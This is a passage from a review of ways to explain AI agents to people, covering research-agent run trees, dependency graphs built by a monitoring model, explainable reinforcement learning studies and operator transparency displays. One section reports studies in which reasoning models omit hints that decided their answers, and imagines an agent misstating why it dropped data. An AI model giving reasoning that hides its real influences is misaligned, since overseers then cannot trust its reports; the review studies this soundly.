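Suh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher who studies why language models fail at certain tasks even when they can look up relevant documents. After a 90-minute run, he notices that the agent collected few papers on one topic. The tree shows that the agent ruled the topic out because it considered the question underspecified, and he decides to return to it. He then traces a surprising finding back to its experiment and reads the code. He doubts the size of the effect after seeing that the agent counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording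 exactly.

He used the tree to find the right experiment, but he found the scoring rule by reading the code, and the engineer would probably have to do the same. A ruled-out branch called "heating" would make her curious, but the missing sols might appear only in a script. Several of the errors in the interviews were of this kind, and a tree of research directions won't necessarily show them.

### Comparing Atlas with a chat window

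Suh and colleagues then asked 14 researchers for two research goals each and had the agent carry out one run per goal. On average, the runs lasted 84 minutes and contained 170 artifacts. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and an artifact viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. Participants had largely the same information in both cases, since the standard workspace also included the agent's full account of what it had pursued, deferred and ruled out, but as a long text.

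| Median rating | Standard workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1–7, higher is better) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the artifacts (1–7, higher is better) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0–20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Decision transparency covered whether participants could tell what the agent chose, why, and what it considered but didn't pursue. Much of the gain came from the abandoned directions, which participants often failed to find in the chat. Eight participants treated these directions as a list of things they might try next.

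The gain was smaller for goal connection, which covered whether participants could tell if the agent's findings and choices served the research question. Nine participants rated Atlas higher, and the other five rated the two systems equally. A card can describe how a step was meant to serve the goal, but participants' comments suggest that some still had to read the final documents to judge whether a finding answered the question. They could do that equally well in either workspace, which may explain the smaller gain.

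These are all self-reports. Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether participants understood the runs more accurately, found more errors or made better decisions about their research. Every participant felt more confident about choosing next steps with Atlas, which is good only if the confidence was justified. People can easily become overconfident in explanations, as the next section describes.

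The two conditions also used different runs. Those in the standard workspace happened to contain more artifacts, an average of 190 compared with 151 in Atlas, so some of the extra workload may have come from having more to review. The numbers varied so much between participants that it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

Six participants went on to use Atlas for their own work for about a week, and the best evidence about accuracy comes from one of them. This participant had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Such a record should expose this kind of mistake, but one case can't show how often it does. Most participants stayed in the chat that week and didn't discover the other displays on their own.

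### Building a graph from the log

The Atlas tree organizes a run by the choices made during it, while two other systems organize it by how the pieces of work depended on each other, much as causal links do for a plan.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) infers the dependencies between an agent's actions from a finished log. The log lists actions in the order they happened, which hides most of the dependencies because an action may use a file from fifty steps earlier and have nothing to do with the step just before it. AgentTrails looks for identifying strings in each action's output, such as filenames, storage IDs and web addresses, and links that action to any later one whose input contains one of them.

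In the battery example, suppose step 12 saves a file of cleaned data and step 90 reads that file to draw the final chart. The engineer could follow the links back from the chart to the file, then to the script that dropped the coldest sols. A dependency graph would probably be more useful for tracing this mistake than a tree of research directions.

Some dependencies leave no exact match. If the agent reads "31%" in one output and types 0.31 into a later script, no filename connects the two. AgentTrails stores similar values and terms as possible links, and a language model can then suggest changes to the graph. AgentTrails accepts a change only if it refers to real actions and data and doesn't make an action depend on something that happened later. It keeps exact matches separate from weaker links so a reader can see how much evidence supports each one.

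AgentTrails can also combine several runs of the same task. To decide whether two actions in different runs correspond, it calculates a similarity score

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s scores the similarity of two actions on one feature, such as the tool's name or the structure of its inputs and outputs, from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The method then merges similar actions into one node and records how many runs contained it. In an example with gene data, the best-scoring run went directly from two datasets to the result, while lower-scoring runs made extra calls that led away from the main path.

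If the engineer had five runs and only one dropped the cold sols, that step would stand out in the combined graph. If all five dropped them, the step would look like standard practice.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on examples and haven't tested it with users. They have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs to measure the system's accuracy, but they haven't finished the full evaluation.

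*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the agent's subtasks while the agent is still working, so that a person could notice a problem before the run ends. The agent reports each completed subtask to a second language model, the monitor, which adds it to the graph and chooses which earlier subtasks to record as its dependencies. A separate program rejects any entry that refers to a missing subtask or would create a loop, and nobody can change an entry afterwards.

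Five experts used the system to reproduce research in seven case studies. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links correct. On a five-point scale, they gave the graph an average of 4.29 for usability, compared with 2.51 for reading raw dialogue, logs and code. The 2.51 average may be unreliable because one of the seven scores behind it is 0.8, below the scale's minimum of 1.

The monitor sometimes failed to link preparatory steps to the experiments that needed them, or to link every experiment to the final report. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, so that independent experiments looked like a sequence. Someone reading such a graph would think the agent had tried the second experiment because of the first. The accuracy score seems to count only the links the monitor drew, so missing links might not lower it.

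The three systems differ most in where their information comes from.

| | AgentTrails | Graph of Trace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link means that | one action used another's output | one subtask depended on another | the agent moved from one direction or step to the next |
| Main source of the links | matching strings in the log | a second language model | the agent's own account |
| Includes rejected directions | no | no | yes |

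An option that the agent rejected usually leaves no file behind, so a graph of files and actions can't include it. Gao and colleagues also instruct the agent not to report its planning or explanations to the monitor. This keeps the graph tidy but leaves out much of what the researchers in the Atlas interviews wanted to know. Atlas includes the rejected options because it relies on the agent to describe them.

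### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Relying on the agent's description is also a problem because its instructions may prompt some of what it reports. The Atlas agent works in cycles of five turns, in which it explores, chooses a direction, analyses, experiments and reflects. In two of those turns, the instructions call for a list of two or three deferred directions. An average run has about 16 turns, or just over three cycles, so these requests alone would produce roughly 13 to 19 deferred directions, compared with the 22 that the average run recorded.

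A language-model agent that has to list two or three alternatives can nearly always produce some, so the list doesn't prove that it weighed them before choosing, though it may have seriously considered them all. The reasons it records for rejecting them are weak evidence too. "Ruled out because the question was underspecified" could be why the agent dropped a topic, or just a sensible sentence it wrote because the format required a reason.

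Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models that write out their reasoning before answering leave out a real influence on the answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

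In another part of the study, researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of these tasks it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

The experiment used short questions and models from early 2025, so its percentages don't apply directly to current agents on long tasks. A model can also use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, which is much harder to do in a two-day project. But the experiment still shows that reasoning can look complete and omit what decided the answer. In the battery run, the agent might write that it dropped some sols because their data were incomplete, when the actual reason was that they made a script crash.

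The engineer can check the report without settling this by putting the cold sols back and rerunning the analysis. If heating now explains the drain, leaving them out was a mistake whatever the reason. The agent's real reason matters more when she wants to predict what it will do next time, because an agent that drops whatever makes its scripts crash is likely to drop other things too.

Some of the text an agent writes during a long run is more likely to be faithful because the agent later uses it. At the end of each cycle, the Atlas agent writes a note on what the next cycle should build on, and it reads that note before choosing a new direction. Researchers could test how much the note matters by editing it and seeing whether the agent changes direction. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they altered the plan inside a Sokoban agent's network and the agent took a different route.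 Suh and colleagues report no such test for Atlas.

Even without that problem, the record can omit the agent's reasons. During the week of free use, two participants looked for the reasoning behind the agent's branching decisions and found only the sequence of steps. Suh and colleagues want future versions to record the criteria behind each choice, including why it suited the goal.

### Language models that explain another agent

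Many trained agents write nothing about their work. A language model can write explanations for them, but it may describe what a sensible agent would do instead of what the agent is doing.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by giving the language model a simplified copy of the agent's policy. Their method has three steps:

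1. Train a decision tree, which chooses an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. The training data include situations that the tree itself gets into, so that it can learn from its own mistakes.
2. For the action in question, extract the path through the tree, which is the list of questions and answers that led to it.
3. Give the path to a language model, along with a description of the task and a few example explanations, and ask it to explain the action.

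The method was tested on a simulated rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them. Others explored every room first, and a third group followed a fixed route and ignored everything they found.

Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both a pile of rubble and an unexplored room. The move fits either of the first two strategies. But if the path through the tree tests only whether rooms have been explored, the engineer is probably exploring.

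A human expert checked 20 GPT-4 explanations for each combination of behaviour and method. The situations for the first two behaviours in this table were ambiguous in the way just described.

| Explanations that identified the agent's strategy | With the tree path | With examples of past behaviour | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
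| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a rescue task was trying to rescue people. Its explanations were often right when that was true and almost always wrong when it wasn't, though the wrong ones presumably sounded just as reasonable. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might learn more from the examples of past behaviour, but any model would have to guess if it had only an ambiguous move to go on.

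The tree path also reduced hallucinations, or invented facts, in every category that Zhang and colleagues checked. The language model sometimes hallucinated more when given examples of past behaviour than when given nothing, apparently because it was more cautious when it had less information.

The method worked less well for distant aims. When an agent was exploring, 70% of the explanations named the right room if the agent was about to reach it, but only 25% did if it was more than one step away. Even in the distant cases, 90% of the explanations correctly identified the general strategy as exploration.

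In one study, 29 people, mostly university students, predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and then predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were significantly higher with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations from past behaviour, or the bare list of the tree's rules. The odds ratios ranged from about 4 to 18, although the paper's main text and appendix report them for different comparisons. Participants did about as well with the tree-based explanations as with a human expert's, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

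Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They predicted much better with the tree-based explanations than with those from past behaviour, but didn't significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, so it is unwise to rely on readers to catch them.

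The tree only approximates the agent's behavior. It chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue task, depending on the agent's role and strategy, and 75% of the time in another simple game. The system explains an action only when the two agree, so some of the agent's actions, perhaps the strangest ones, go unexplained. Even when they agree, the agent may have chosen the action for a different reason than the one the tree gives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to predict the agent's next move, but an engineer who needs to correct the agent has to know what actually drives it.

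The decision trees also need a short list of facts as input, such as which rooms contain rubble. They can't yet use images, and they would be hard to apply to an agent that has read a night's worth of telemetry and its own notes.

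## Which explanation formats help people grasp an agent's goal

In the rescue experiment in the previous section, some people liked an explanation that didn't fit the agent's strategy, so their approval was a poor sign that it had worked. To find out what an explanation achieves, researchers have to ask people questions about the agent that have right answers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers who study learned agents do this too rarely. Researchers often leave people out of their evaluations or ask only for opinions, which can change with how a question is worded and who answers it.

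### Questions with a right answer

Suppose the rover is a learned agent, and an operator has just read an explanation of why it went to sleep. Gyevnar and Towers' measures lead to questions like these:

| Measure | Question for the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the rover do when it wakes? | One action out of thousands reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | What is the rover trying to achieve overall? | Researchers must train several agents with different goals |
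| Subgoal | What is it trying to achieve over the next few steps? | There is no agreed right answer |
| Change of decision | What would have to be different for it to take the photograph? | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |
| Team performance | Do she and the rover get more done together? | A team can do well without explanations |

In a goal test, researchers train several agents in the same environment, each with a different reward function. They show people a situation and an explanation of one agent's decision, then ask them to choose that agent's goal from a list. The right answer is the goal the researchers built into that agent's reward function.

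Researchers can't check people's guesses about an agent's subgoals against a correct answer, because none exists. In one of Gyevnar and Towers' examples, an agent controls a soldier in a small grid world where skeletons threaten a villager, and the soldier heads for a bridge. Its subgoal could be to cross the bridge, reach the nearest skeleton or protect the villager. All three fit the steps it takes, and training gave the agent a reward function but no list of intermediate aims to show which is right. Researchers can label subgoals by hand, but then they are measuring whether participants agree with their labels.

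A planner's subgoals are easier to check than a learned agent's, because its plan contains causal links. If someone says that the rover drills to get a core to seal, an operator can confirm this from the plan. For learned agents, the lack of an agreed answer matters because many of an operator's questions are about what happens between the next action and the final goal.

Goal tests have weaknesses too. Someone who said the CoinRun agent was heading for the end of the level would be right, but would fail a test that used the agent's training reward as the correct answer. Goal tests also can't assess explanations that name the goal, because these give the answer away. Yet an operator may need an explanation of this kind, such as "the rover is saving charge for the rock sample".

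### Four ways to explain Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran a goal test with a video game. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and for each ghost eaten while it is blue |
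| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. Towers and colleagues included it because people who debug agents have to recognise irrational behaviour as well as sensible play.

They explained the agents' decisions in four formats:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a chart and a short text summarising the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
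- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

The 100 participants came from a crowdsourcing website, lived in North America or the UK and spoke English as their first language. Each answered four questions per format and rated their confidence in every answer, which gave 400 answers per format. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

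| Format | Correct answers | Confident or very confident answers | Correct among the confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behaviour | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

The video was the only format with which people did clearly better than guessing on every goal. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with 9 for the reward summary, 8 for the next action and 5 for the saliency map. About 5 in 100 people would do that well by guessing. The best participant got nine of the 16 questions right overall.

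### Why some goals were easier to recognise

The video worked best for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts, which people identified 69.3% of the time. They identified the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time, choosing pills and ghosts as its goal slightly more often (46 answers) than dots (41). The mistake is understandable, because an agent that clears the maze of dots also eats the pills on its way.

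The agent whose goal was to lose a life caused similar confusion. People identified that goal in 45 answers, but in 28 answers they said the agent was pursuing pills and ghosts, perhaps because running into a ghost to die looks much like hunting one. The coin at the end of the level posed the same problem.

With the reward summary, people recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so the sign was enough to identify it. Telling the others apart required more thought. For instance, an agent that survives earns the same reward at every step, while one that hunts ghosts earns rewards less often. Most participants couldn't use the chart's evidence about the goal, and about half missed even the negative sign.

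The sentence about the next action seemed to help people recognize the goal of survival, which they identified 46.5% of the time. However, they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers across all goals. Someone who picked it that often at random would correctly identify 36% of the agents with that goal, so a preference for that answer accounts for much of the apparent success. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

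The saliency maps misled people more consistently. The most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often mistook the agent whose goal was to lose a life for one that ate dots. A saliency map can help someone identify a goal only if the parts of the screen that influence the network are the ones the person expects to matter for that goal, and here they apparently weren't.

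### Confident and wrong

Participants were often confident in wrong answers. Suppose an operator acts when she is confident about an agent's goal and asks a colleague when she isn't. If she performed like these participants, she would act on a wrong belief in about 40 of every 100 cases when given descriptions of the next action, and in 29 when given the video.

It would also be about 29 with the reward summary, although that format led to far fewer correct answers than the video. People found the summary hard to understand, which made them more cautious. An unpopular format can therefore do less damage than one people find easy, though this is no reason to make explanations confusing.

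For the video, people's confidence was a fairly useful guide to their accuracy. They were right in 31% of the answers they felt unconfident about and 60% of those they were very confident about. With descriptions of the next action, they were right in only 21% of their very confident answers, which is worse than guessing, though there were only 48 such answers.

Ratings of the formats were even less informative. People felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, yet identified nearly twice as many goals with the videos. Within each format, participants who reported greater understanding or found the task easier weren't more accurate. Sado and colleagues cite Hase and Bansal, who similarly found that explanations people considered good weren't necessarily helpful.

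A simple sentence about an agent's next action, such as "Ms. Pac-Man moves left," is clear but contains little information about the agent's goal. Because the sentence is easy to understand, people may think they have understood the agent.

Thinking for longer did little to prevent wrong answers. For three formats, correct and incorrect answers took about the same time. For the next-action descriptions, correct answers took longer, perhaps because people imagined how the action might serve each goal. That result is tentative, since one of four such tests could easily reach this level of significance by chance.

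### What a game with lay players leaves open

The experiment shows that people who receive explanations can be badly overconfident. But it had no group that saw the game situation without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence, if any, the explanations caused.

The formats also differed in several ways. The video showed a stretch of behaviour while the saliency map covered a single decision, so the video may have helped more because it covered a longer period, not because it was a video. A written account of the same behaviour might work nearly as well and would be much easier to send from Mars.

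The use of lay participants is another limitation, particularly because the test is meant to resemble debugging. An engineer knows what a reward is and would probably notice a row of negative numbers at once. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them. Towers and colleagues would write clearer descriptions next time and add attention checks to the survey. They also note that the agents sometimes played badly for their own goals, which may have made the goals harder to recognise.

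Operators of a planned mission usually know its official goal and rarely have to pick it from a list. They usually want to know whether a puzzling action serves that goal. When the rover sleeps before drilling, for example, a video of past behaviour might help if the rover has often done this before. The video would be less useful on the first cold night of a new campaign, when there may be no similar situation to show.

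### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, offers more favourable evidence for reward-based explanations. Most of its 124 participants had experience of strategy games. Only 46 described the agent as trying to maximise its long-term score, but 36 of them had seen reward bars. Of the 13 who noted that it was considering future consequences, nine had seen the bars.

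One likely reason is that the bars had labels such as "enemy fort destroyed", so people could see what the agent expected to gain or lose. The summary for Ms. Pac-Man gave only amounts and times. Labels for dots and ghosts would probably have made the goals much easier to identify, but would have revealed the answers to the test.

Saliency maps also helped Anderson and colleagues' participants notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death, sometimes attacking wherever it could do the most damage. Of the 15 people who described this, 10 had seen the maps.

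The group with both bars and maps gave the best descriptions overall, but at three of the 14 decision points it made the worst predictions of the agent's next move, and people with no explanation made the best. At one of these points, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations often guessed this rule, while some with both formats considered it but rejected it because they were trying to account for everything they had seen.

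People given both formats also ran out of time more often, 17 times compared with 10 for all the other groups combined. Using both added more time than the bars and maps had added separately, presumably because people had to work out how the two fitted together.

Explanations seemed most useful when the agent's choice was surprising. At one point, 77% of participants expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened an ally, but it attacked a different enemy. Most of those who predicted this correctly had seen reward bars. At four easier points, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly. An operator might therefore do better with explanations she can request than with a screen that always shows everything.

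*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), by Septon and colleagues, also supports reward bars. An earlier study had found little benefit from adding saliency maps to short summaries of an agent's behaviour. Septon and colleagues added reward decomposition instead, and it contributed substantially to people's understanding. They point out that the agent learns the decomposed reward values in training and uses them to choose actions, whereas researchers compute saliency maps afterwards, which may not accurately reflect how the agent chooses.

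### Showing what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find out why an agent had failed. A world model is a network that predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. Singh and colleagues added a second network that works in reverse. If a user names an action she expected, the system predicts the result of that action, then works backwards to a picture of the situation in which the agent would have chosen it.

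The 70 participants watched a simulated robot try to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. The recipes were fictional so that common sense wouldn't help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed the robot's surroundings, for example by moving or blocking an object it needed. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, what the robot had expected.

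Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
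| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

This is a large improvement, and the explanation group took no longer and reported less mental effort. But participants already knew that the goal was to make coffee, so the experiment didn't test whether such pictures help people identify a goal. The task was narrower, and the explanation was close to a spot-the-difference puzzle. On the rover, a picture of a clear road beside a photograph of a blocked one might explain a detour very well, but a picture can't so easily show that the battery will be too low next week.

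People with explanations also reported more trust, although they had just watched the robot fail four times. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained it so narrowly that small changes would disrupt its behaviour. The added trust would be misplaced if it was in the robot itself, though people might reasonably have trusted the explanation more. The study didn't test whether people could use what they had learned to get the behaviour they wanted by changing the robot's surroundings.

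### Three levels of information for operators

Research on military operators starts from a different problem. Operators often have little time, and they have to decide whether to accept an agent's plan. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model for the US Army Research Laboratory that sorts what an operator might need to know into three levels:

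| Level | What the operator learns | For the skipped photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | The rover will sleep until morning, and its goal is next week's rock sample |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The photograph would use charge that the drill needs |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | There will probably be enough charge to drill, unless the nights get colder |

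Causal links and goal conflicts provide information for level 2, while expected rewards and events belong to level 3. Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs every level. In an emergency, she might need only the proposed action and its likely result.

They also do not expect more information always to increase trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They aim for calibrated trust, which means that people accept an agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

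Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). (A UxV is any unmanned vehicle.) Participants played an operator directing several vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

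Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the basic plan. Another added the agent's reasoning about matters such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure of, for instance how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives figures from which one can work out these results:

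| Participants' decision | Basic plan | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Participants were right in about 68% of the missions when they saw only the basic plan, 80% when they also saw the reasoning, and 86% when they saw the uncertainty as well. Always accepting the recommendation would have been right in 62.5%. With the fuller displays, participants accepted more of the good advice and less of the bad, so the added information helped them judge the plans rather than just persuading them. Their workload and response times didn't increase.

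This is among the best evidence that explanations improve supervision, but the conditions were favourable because the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language-model agent that gives a plausible but false reason could make supervision worse. The fullest display was meant to represent level 3, but it described uncertainty without adding a prediction of each plan's outcome, so it provides little evidence about explaining an action by a distant outcome.

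### When more information stops helping

Other experiments did show participants predicted outcomes, with mixed results. Bhaskara reviews one by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints. Some saw only the routes, some also saw the reasons for the agent's suggestions, and some saw both plus predictions of how each choice would affect resources for the whole mission. People who saw the predictions used less fuel than those who saw only the routes, but more than those who saw the reasons without the predictions. Battery use did not differ in this way.

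Selkowitz and colleagues had participants monitor a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and paused the simulation to ask what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants who saw predicted outcomes answered the questions about reasons and consequences better than those who saw only the robot's reasoning. When the display also included uncertainty, scores were no longer reliably better than with reasoning alone.

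In another experiment by Wright and colleagues, an agent suggested new routes for a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer bad suggestions. When it also said how old that information was, the improvement disappeared. Knowing that a fog report is an hour old should help only people who know how quickly fog clears. For others, the extra fact may just make the decision harder.

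Bhaskara found no consistent effect on trust. Mercado and colleagues' participants trusted the agent's decisions more when they saw its reasoning and uncertainty than when they saw only the plan. In Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment, showing predicted outcomes raised trust, but trust was no longer clearly higher when uncertainty was shown too. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust also stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. That could be a good result, because people have reason to be careful with an uncertain prediction.

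The findings on workload are more consistent. Three experiments in Bhaskara's review measured perceived workload, and none found that it changed with the amount of information. Response times mostly stayed the same too, although in one experiment people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more to read. But these tasks were short and simulated, and an operator who reads such displays all day for months might find that the amount of information does affect their workload.

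The disagreement arises partly because the "high transparency" display showed uncertainty in one experiment, predicted outcomes in another and the age of a report in a third. Bhaskara also notes that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that showing the proposed action and its likely outcome is enough when time is short.

Research on ships has involved professional navigators. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes a study in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and running aground. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that in collision avoidance, transparency affected people's situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. The workload result matches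 the military findings. However, navigators can soon see the purpose of a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, while the purpose of a rover's nap doesn't become clear so quickly.

Underwater vehicles would be better for testing explanations of long-term goals. Gavriilidis and colleagues describe a system whose messages give the operator mostly level 1 information, and they report no user study of it. An experiment could add each trip's purpose and chance of success to the messages, then check whether operators become better at deciding when to call a vehicle back.

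### Matching the format to the question

No format did best at everything, and the experiments asked such different questions that their percentages can't rank the formats. They do give some guidance on where to start:

| What the person wants to know | Format with some support | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| What is this agent trying to achieve? | Video of its behaviour in similar situations | 100 lay people, in a video game |
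| Why did it prefer this action? | Reward bars with labels, beside a view of the situation | 124 people without AI training, in a strategy game |
| What made it fail? | Picture of the situation it expected | 70 online participants, in a simulated kitchen |
| Should I accept its plan? | The plan with its reasoning and uncertainty | People playing the role of operators |

When a system has an explicit goal, as a planner does, the explanation should simply state it. Video is more useful when nobody can be sure what goal a learned agent is pursuing. Reward bars can show an engineer what the agent values, but they need clear labels. For a plan awaiting approval, there is a stronger case for adding the system's reasoning than for adding all its predictions.

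None of these experiments tested professionals on a mission with a goal weeks away. Perseverance's science planners gave positive feedback on Crosscheck, and researchers rated Atlas highly, but neither result shows that people drew more correct conclusions. Professionals might do much better than lay participants because they know the equipment and the task. They might also be more confident in a wrong interpretation, especially if it resembles something they have seen.

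A test with such a team could measure understanding instead of relying on opinions. Experimenters could give science planners a schedule that is missing a photograph, with and without an explanation, and ask which change would restore it. They could check the answers by rerunning the scheduler. They could also ask how the change would affect next week's rock sample, but someone would first have to extend the model beyond the day's plan to score that answer.
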